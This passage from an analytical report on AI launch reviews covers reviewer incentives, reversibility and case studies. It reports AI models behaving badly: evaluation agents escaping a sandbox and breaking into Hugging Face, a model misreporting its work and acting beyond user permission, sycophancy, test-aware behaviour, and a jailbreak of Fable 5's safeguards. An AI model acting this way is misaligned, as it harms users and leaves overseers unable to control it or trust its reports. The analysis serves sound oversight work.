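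The ministry's team gave the project to a fairly junior person without enough supervision. The team signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports carefully or otherwise checking it. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that people had assumed they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturer. The team later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable".

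QinetiQ should have caught both failures. It sent someone to the critical handover meeting without a proper briefing, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

Like the final reviewer in the calculation, the ministry's team and QinetiQ trusted that somebody else had done the careful work. All three organisations also tended to assume that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident.

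The case differs from the calculation in one respect. BAE Systems knew that its check was incomplete and hid how incomplete it was, so the people who relied on it were misled as well as careless. Even so, anyone who read the reports properly should have noticed that so many hazards were still open.

The companies' first responses were guarded. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE Systems as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ wanted time to digest the report and said it would learn from it. Most of the wreckage did disappear, and investigators had to settle for the most probable cause, but that uncertainty does not excuse signing a safety case with so much of the work unfinished.

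People at the ministry also had little to gain by objecting. Haddon-Cave described a culture that rewarded conformity and had so many committees that it was hard to say who was responsible for what. A former senior officer told him that people had once won promotion by being on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be "on top of your budget". The Review's chapter on the cuts, which UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association, has put online, lists a target of cutting the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20% by 2005/06.

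Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and have the armed forces write them in-house, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. AI companies already do most of this work in-house. That makes it easier for the final reviewer to question the people who did the tests, but the reviewer and the testers all work for the company that wants to launch.

### Reporting lines and shares at AI companies

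A reviewer risks more by objecting if the people who want the launch also control their job. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who frequently object may need the leaders they have obstructed to reappoint them each year. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Co-founders are harder to punish than ordinary employees, but they also tend to have more money at stake in the company's success.

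No AI company appears to have published a pay scheme that rewards staff for getting a launch approved or for stopping one, but share ownership is better documented. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

A reviewer who owns shares in the company can lose money from a disaster as well as a delay, so shares do not always encourage a launch. But they reflect only the company's losses. Suppose a delay costs the company $200 million, while an unsafe model does $10 billion of harm, of which the company pays $1 billion. A reviewer who considered only the company's losses would block the launch if the chance that the model was unsafe exceeded 20%, while one who considered everyone's losses would block it if the chance exceeded 2%.

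### What objectors can say and who protects them

A reviewer who loses the argument can resign and tell people why. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from it.

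The clause made it less risky to overrule an objector, because someone who left in protest could have lost a lot of money by explaining why. Employees could still object inside the company. Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. In October 2024 it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose them in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

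The law now protects some objectors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the authorities, or to certain people in the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

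The law fits launch reviewers well because it covers people who assess catastrophic risks. But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It would probably not protect a reviewer for objecting that a model flatters vulnerable users. A ban on retaliation also does little for a reviewer who just stops being invited to important meetings.

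### Competition and the promise to pause

The downside of objecting also depends on what competitors will do. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a delay may lose customers while doing little to protect the public. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

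Anthropic originally promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and no longer commits to stopping when it doesn't have a significant lead over them.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the paused company would be less able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

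Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* magazine he was worried that losing clear thresholds that could halt development might let danger grow gradually, without any one moment that set off an alarm. Other critics said the original promise was meant for exactly those times when stopping would be expensive, so giving it up under competitive pressure defeated its purpose.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company taken alone, but every other company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The companies resemble the reviewers who each skip a check because of what they expect from the others, except that each company expects the others to go ahead.

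The old promise also gave objectors inside Anthropic some protection. They could say that the safeguards were inadequate and that the company had already agreed to stop in that case. Under the new policy, they may also have to argue that a delay is worthwhile despite the competition, which is harder to show and easier to hold against them personally. But an unconditional promise may tempt staff to declare doubtful safeguards adequate because stopping is so drastic, and the new policy reduces that temptation. The old promise also gave objectors less protection if Anthropic would not have kept it.

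### What makes a wrong approval costly

Lawsuits over a wrong approval can target individuals as well as the company. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees who they said had taken part in or authorised decisions to bypass safety testing. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Whatever the outcome, the complaint gives reviewers reason to think that having many other signatures on a launch may not protect them.

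Fines mostly fall on the company. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation of its Act, which is small compared with the revenue from a major model. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which is enough to change how a chief executive weighs the decision.

Public inquiries can also single people out. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Nimrod Review named and criticised ten individuals. That criticism came three years after the crash and more than four years after the safety case was finished, but anyone who had held up the safety case in 2004 would have had to answer for the delay immediately.

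Fear of blame doesn't always lead to better checks. A reviewer can protect themselves by examining the model properly, but collecting another signature or commissioning another report is usually quicker. Because lawyers can demand internal documents in a lawsuit, a written objection makes it riskier for the company to overrule the reviewer. Managers may therefore prefer to hear doubts in conversation, which leaves no record for the next reviewer to read.

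## How the ability to undo a release changes the decision

A reviewer with doubts about a model has less reason to press them if the company can withdraw the model next week. A mistaken approval then seems fixable, while a delay costs money today. Sometimes this is a sound reason to approve, and it also affects how much weight reviewers should give their own findings.

### How the loss ratio decides when reviewers defer

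If blocking an unsafe model does no harm, a reviewer minimises expected harm by approving when the odds that the model is safe exceed the loss ratio (the harm of a wrong approval divided by the harm of a wrong block). At odds of 9:1 that the model is safe, approval is better unless launching an unsafe model is more than nine times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

In the earlier cascade example, the odds started even and the two mistakes were equally bad. Suppose instead that 90% of candidate models are safe and that each reviewer's finding is right 70% of the time. The odds that a model is safe then start at 9:1, rise to 21:1 after a favourable finding, and fall to about 3.9:1 after an unfavourable one. If the loss ratio is below 3.9, even the first reviewer should approve after an unfavourable finding.

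With a higher loss ratio, the first reviewer's approval reveals a favourable finding, so the second reviewer starts from odds of 21:1. If the second reviewer's own finding is unfavourable, the odds return to 9:1. After two informative approvals the odds are 49:1, and an unfavourable finding by the third reviewer lowers them only to 21:1.

| Loss ratio | What the reviewers do | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
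|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.9 | Everyone approves, whatever they find | 100% | 100% |
| 3.9 to 9 | The first uses their own finding; the second and later reviewers defer | 30% | 70% |
| 9 to 21 | The first two use their own findings; the third and later reviewers defer | 9% | 49% |
| Above 21 | The first reviewer blocks, whatever they find | 0% | 0% |

The table is illustrative and, like the earlier example, assumes independent findings. It also assumes that one rejection stops the launch and that reviewers act as if their own verdict decided the outcome. In the last row, no one could approve a model without stronger evidence than one 70% finding.

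Believing that a release is easy to undo lowers the loss ratio, because an unsafe model seems to do less harm before the company withdraws it. Reviewers then start deferring earlier, which is right if the belief is correct. Below a loss ratio of 3.9, the reviews don't affect the decision unless one of them produces much better evidence. At a ratio of 3, for instance, the first reviewer should block only on an unfavourable finding that is right more than 75% of the time.

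The belief may also be wrong. Suppose the true loss ratio is 15 but every reviewer thinks it is 3. Out of 1,000 candidates, they approve all 100 unsafe models, which does as much harm as blocking 1,500 safe ones. Reviewers who knew the true ratio would approve 9 unsafe models and block 459 safe ones, which together do as much harm as blocking 594 safe models.

### The case for releasing a model and watching it

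Some faults are too rare for testers to find. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, testers who run 3,000 conversations have only a 3% chance of seeing it, whereas a million conversations with users would contain about ten examples. Users also bring problems that no tester thought of. If a company can withdraw the model quickly, it may learn more from a limited release than from another month of testing.

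Waiting has drawbacks too. People go without a useful product, and if the company has no further tests worth running, it learns nothing from the delay.

However, the ten examples help only if somebody recognises them. If one affected user in 100 complains, the company should expect no complaints from those million conversations. People may be especially slow to report a model that flatters them or agrees with their mistakes.

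### Why it can pay to wait before an irreversible step

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision should meet a higher standard than its average result suggests. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural land. Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, analysed irreversible investments more generally. If we expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has value, which economists call option value, even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk. Someone who replaces the uncertain future with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

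Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe. A permanent release produces 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 60 units of harm if it is not. The odds of safety are 9:1, which is higher than the loss ratio of 6, so the rule above favours approval. On average the release is worth 3 units (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60).

Now suppose the company could wait three months, lose one unit of benefit, and learn for certain whether the model is safe. It would then release the model only if it were safe, so waiting would be worth 8.1 units (0.9 × 9). The simple rule leaves out this option because it only compares approving the release with blocking it permanently.

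Waiting can be the better choice even if the tests are imperfect. If three more months of testing never flagged a safe model as unsafe, waiting would be better as long as the tests caught more than 15% of unsafe models. If they caught none, waiting would only lose a unit of benefit when the model was safe.

If the company could instead release the model now, learn from three months of use whether it was safe, and withdraw an unsafe model after only 2 units of harm, releasing now would be worth 8.8 units, which is better than waiting. The arguments for delay and for releasing the model and monitoring it are therefore compatible. Which one applies depends on how much harm the company can undo and whether it can learn enough without releasing the model.

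### What it takes to undo a release

A company needs to know whether it can switch a model off, how long staff would take to notice a fault and then withdraw the model, how much harm the model would do in the meantime, and how far users and customers would have come to depend on it. All of these affect how much harm an unsafe release does. Some harm also continues after the withdrawal because, for example, nobody can make a stolen document secret again.

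Suppose blocking a safe model loses 10 units of value and releasing an unsafe one does 1 unit of harm a day. If staff notice the fault after 25 days and withdraw the model in one, the loss ratio is 2.6 and, according to the table above, everyone would approve. If staff take 100 days to notice, the ratio rises to about 10 and two reviewers should use their own findings. Cutting the withdrawal time from a day to an hour barely changes the ratio in either case.

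Customers' dependence on the model raises the ratio in two ways. If the company keeps the model running for another 80 days because customers complain, the ratio rises to about 18. If the eventual withdrawal also does 40 units of harm to people who built their work around the model, the ratio reaches 22, and the first reviewer should have blocked the release. Yet the company could have truthfully said at the launch meeting that it could switch the model off within a day.

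Nobody appears to have measured whether the phrase "we can roll it back" makes AI reviewers less careful. Sagan's argument about extra safeguards gives a reason to expect that it does, since people who feel protected may take bigger risks. Launch reviewers can leave rare faults to the staff who monitor the live model, and those staff can assume that a model with so many approvals needs little watching. Nobody then has the job of deciding when to reverse the release, so it isn't reversible in practice.

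### Open weights, staged access and restricted features

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights can later remove the download page, but it cannot recall copies people already have. Users can also train the model further and weaken its safeguards. Finding a fault quickly therefore limits the harm much less than it would with a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer or its partners control.

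The same permanence can protect users. While investigating a break-in in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This also kept the records, which contained stolen credentials, within the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

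A developer can host a model before publishing its weights, which gives the developer time to learn before taking a step that can't be undone. However, hosting reveals little about what people will do with the model once they can alter it, and what they do with it then may be the main danger.

With staged access, a company starts with a small share of users. Suppose a fault would cause 100 harmful conversations a day if everyone had the model. Staff recognise the pattern after 50 such conversations and then need two days to investigate and withdraw the model:

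| Who has access | Harmful conversations a day | Days until withdrawal | Total harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 10% of users | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 1% of users | 1 | 52 | 52 |

Smaller stages reduce the harm but take longer to reveal the fault. If the company gives the model to 1% of users for two weeks, it will see only 14 harmful conversations. If it then launches to everyone, the total still comes to 250. A final reviewer who hears that a small release went well therefore needs to know whether it lasted long enough to reveal a fault.

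Developers can also restrict features instead of users. Anthropic did both when it released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially dangerous requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A company can tighten a classifier without withdrawing the model, so a fault in one area need not interrupt other uses.

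### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

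The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic, government bodies and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. The episode therefore gives some support to the view that testing before release will always miss something.

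How much they missed is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. It objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the weaker models could check at least part of the claim.

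The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* counted 19 days of suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, and IBTimes UK reported that developers had complained about the tighter limits.

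The suspension is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at short notice and restore it later. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so on its own initiative, because Anthropic was obeying an order it disagreed with. The model was also only three days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. Anthropic had to interrupt access for all users because it had no way to separate those covered by the order from everyone else.

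The suspension was itself reversible, which matters when the evidence is unclear. If the alarm was false, users lost 19 days with a new model and got back a somewhat more restrictive version. That is a real loss, but much smaller than if the model had been cancelled for good. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses by severity, so that companies and governments can agree on when to act. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for reporting bypasses around the clock.

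### The day after GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI had much more trouble removing a model that people were used to. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and retired GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the release notes and points out that there was no notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

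The next day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In April, OpenAI had withdrawn a faulty update to GPT-4o but kept the model itself, whereas this time people lost a version they had used for a long time.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed emotional attachment to it. Some people had built working methods around GPT-4o's habits, which a more capable successor did not share, and others described losing a friend.

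These percentages do not measure how common such dependence was. The posts came from only 381 accounts on one platform, and all were in English and used the protest's hashtag. Wu collected a much larger sample of 61,846 posts up to March 2026, but also through the hashtag. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the protest began, most of whom presumably never posted about it. The protest still changed the company's decision within a day, so a fairly small group of dependent users can make a withdrawal hard to sustain.

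OpenAI did not present the August removal as an emergency safety measure, and a company facing an urgent danger might not have reversed it. But days before the removal, in a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If a model encourages people to rely on it too much, that is a reason to withdraw it, but those users will also resist the withdrawal.

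Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights. Notice and a choice between old and new models might therefore have reduced the anger, but a company can't offer either if it needs to withdraw an unsafe model immediately. OpenAI did give notice the second time, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). By then, newer models had more of the warmth people missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The final withdrawal came about six months after the first attempt.

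### Harm before anyone approves a launch

A launch review cannot prevent harm a model does during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, running them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models' agents, programs that work through tasks with little supervision, got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

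The main model involved was a research prototype, alongside a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that it never intended to release the prototype, so no launch meeting would have considered it. By contrast, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its public release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

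The company had several chances to stop the tests earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the main dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages it was not supposed to send, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
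- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the affected system and resumed the evaluations. The leaders handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were.
- From 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

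The break-in came two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI took another eight days to begin stopping the evaluations. Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion before OpenAI told it anything. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

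The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' account of OpenAI's technical report. They also reached accounts and systems at other companies. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model. That stopped it from doing further harm, but could not undo the copying of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had put some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI could have ended the evaluation at any time, but this was of little use until somebody recognised the danger and decided to act.

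OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after improving the system using what it learned from the incident. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

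Laws on internal use require less. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that California's law requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to review their safeguards when deciding on extensive internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for those safeguards. One legal commentator quoted in the article thought the Hugging Face breach would not count as an incident that developers must report. To catch such dangers earlier, a company could require approval before risky evaluations, or a safety case before training.

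## What the recorded AI launch decisions show

When an approved model turns out to be faulty, there are at least four possible explanations. Later reviewers may have deferred to earlier verdicts. Momentum may have led the company to proceed despite doubts that would have stopped the launch a month earlier. The decision-maker may have considered an objection and overruled it. Or everyone may have honestly agreed because the evidence was poor.

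To avoid repeating the mistake, a company needs to know which of these happened. Hiding earlier verdicts from reviewers won't help if the tests can't detect the fault, and a better test won't help if the person deciding discounts the result.

### Records that would separate the explanations

Two short notes from each reviewer would answer much of the question. Before seeing anyone else's verdict, the reviewer would record what they found. Just before signing, they would record how likely they now thought it was that the model was safe.

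If reviewers wrote the second note honestly, readers could tell who had been persuaded by the earlier approvals and who had signed despite doubts, either to protect their reputation or because it seemed too late to stop.

| Explanation | Finding before seeing other verdicts | Belief when signing | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to earlier verdicts | Unfavourable for some who approved | Favourable | Later reviewers saw verdicts but little of the evidence behind them |
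| Momentum | Either | Often doubtful | The same evidence would have stopped the launch before the company made its commitments |
| Objection heard and overruled | Unfavourable for the objector | Favourable for the decider, unfavourable for the objector | The decider read the objection and gave a reason for rejecting it |
| Honest agreement on poor evidence | Favourable | Favourable | None of the tests could have detected the fault |

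The order of the verdicts also matters, since whoever approved first can't have deferred to an earlier verdict. The material the decider received matters too, because a chief executive who saw only a recommendation to launch can't have weighed an objection it left out.

Momentum is the hardest of the four to identify because it requires a comparison over time. An investigator would want the original test schedule, the schedule staff actually followed, and the date the company first promised the launch to anyone outside.

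The explanations can also combine. For example, a deadline might shorten the tests, and everyone might then sincerely agree based on the limited evidence from those tests. In the Challenger case, Thiokol's managers overruled an objection, while NASA's most senior officials approved the launch without knowing that anyone had objected.

No AI company appears to have published notes of this kind for any launch. The cases below are based on companies' statements and journalists' sources, so the explanation given for each is a judgement about which fits best.

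### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest public account of a mistaken approval is OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025. The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The next update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

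OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the kinds that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. For this update, staff added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

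The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

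OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, despite good results elsewhere. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

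Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives examples of what users reported in the meantime. ChatGPT had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted to another that they were a messenger from God. These individual reports don't show how often the model gave such answers.

### Conflicting evidence, wrongly weighed

The GPT-4o decision was not a pure information cascade, because the uneasy testers reported what they had noticed and the company considered it before launching. On OpenAI's account, the company overruled their objection on the basis of poor evidence in favour of launching.

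The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test included the same kind of ratings among its measures. A model that has learned to please users should do well in such a test whether or not it is sycophantic. The offline evaluations couldn't rule out sycophancy either, because none of them tracked it.

Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, that the A/B test goes well for 80% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones, and that testers feel uneasy about 20% of sound updates and 60% of sycophantic ones. If the A/B test goes well but testers feel uneasy, the chance that the update is sycophantic is about 27%. A company that wrongly believed only 30% of sycophantic updates would do well in the A/B test would put the chance at about 11%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a company can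 take the testers seriously and still underestimate the risk by trusting the A/B test too much.

The testers' evidence also had weaknesses. OpenAI did not disclose how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they felt, or whether any recommended against launching. An impression that something is slightly off is hard to act on, particularly when it comes from testers who mostly comment on tone.

OpenAI's description of its choice shows some sign of momentum. The company asked whether the testers' impressions were enough to justify withholding the update, rather than whether the evidence was good enough to justify launching it. This put the burden of proof on the people with doubts, as in the Challenger teleconference. But OpenAI had no public promise to keep, since it expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

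Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The report doesn't establish that staff shortened the tests of this update.

Deference may still have played some part, since the post-mortem does not rule out that other testers had doubts and kept quiet after seeing the good scores. OpenAI also wrote its account after a public failure, when it had reason to present the mistake as a single misjudgement that it knew how to fix. Its admission that testers had noticed something is more credible, because it makes the decision look worse. In July 2025, a Georgetown Law brief listed questions that were still open, including who had authorised the update, what the approval process had been and what internal reports existed.

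### Bard and the first GPT-4o launch

Two earlier cases involved more pressure, but the evidence about them is more disputed. Google released its chatbot Bard as an experiment in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. The New York Times reported the following month that two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group had recommended blocking the release because they thought the chatbot was not ready. According to the newspaper's sources, the group's head then removed the recommendation from the reviewers' risk assessment and played down the risks.

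She disputed this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders had then judged a limited launch with safeguards and disclaimers to be appropriate.

If the newspaper's sources are right, the Bard launch resembles the Challenger launch, because an objection was lost before it reached the decision-makers. If the group's head is right, the leaders received a fuller list of risks, though perhaps not the reviewers' view that Google should wait. The original assessment and the edited version would largely show which account is right, but Google does not appear to have published either document.

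The first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, is better evidence of pressure from a deadline. In July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pushed to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. They completed the tests in one week. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party celebrating the launch.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the Post that the time had been tight but sufficient, and that the company was rethinking how it did such work.

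When OpenAI published its safety results that August, it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, barely above the threshold, and a low risk in the other categories. Its rules at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium, so longer testing might have led to the same decision. The case is decent evidence that a fixed date can shorten a safety check, which is one way momentum works, but nobody has shown that shortening the check changed the verdict. The sycophancy of April 2025 came from a later update, so these tests didn't miss it.

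### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the article at length, researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe.

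Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished, a fault that OpenAI calls "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. As in April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh good results against worrying behaviour, but this time it chose not to launch.

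| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for launching | Good offline scores; users liked it | More capable and less "lazy" |
| Evidence against | Some testers felt it was slightly off | Worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authority |
| Launch test for the fault | None | Yes |
| Public attention beforehand | Little, because OpenAI had not announced it | Intense, after several security incidents |
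| Outcome | Launched, with a rollback starting three days after the rollout finished | Shelved |

OpenAI has not disclosed who made the final decision or what score would have been good enough. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users. If staff had set that bar in writing before testing the model, stopping the launch only required applying it. If they had not, somebody had to judge the results too poor, which would be better evidence of an independent final reviewer.

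The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* includes similar concerns from researchers outside the company. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right, and compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that one could not tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also credited OpenAI but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide.

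### What made it possible to stop

The researchers who doubted GPT-6.1 Astra could point to test results. Someone who can show that a new model lies more often than the one already on sale doesn't have to argue about how much lying is acceptable. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report on a December 2026 post by OpenAI, the company uses fixed tests to compare generations of models and catch this kind of regression. The tests check, among other things, whether a model misleads users or acts without permission. They cover only known problems, and some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

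Comparing a model with its predecessor can also mislead, because the predecessor may be unsafe. If each model has to be only about as good as the last, standards can slip gradually, as they did with the shuttle's O-rings. GPT-6.1 Astra compared poorly with GPT-6 Astra, which was itself an imperfect standard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

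Stopping also did fairly little harm, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and customers already had a powerful new model. In the earlier example of an executive weighing a postponement, waiting was justified if the chance that the model was unsafe exceeded 5%. If a recent predecessor removed four-fifths of the harm of waiting, that threshold would fall to 1%.

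OpenAI could also keep much of its investment. It hoped to reuse the base model, the product of the first and longest stage of training, for further reinforcement learning. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the next Astra model's release to 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation. Since OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version.

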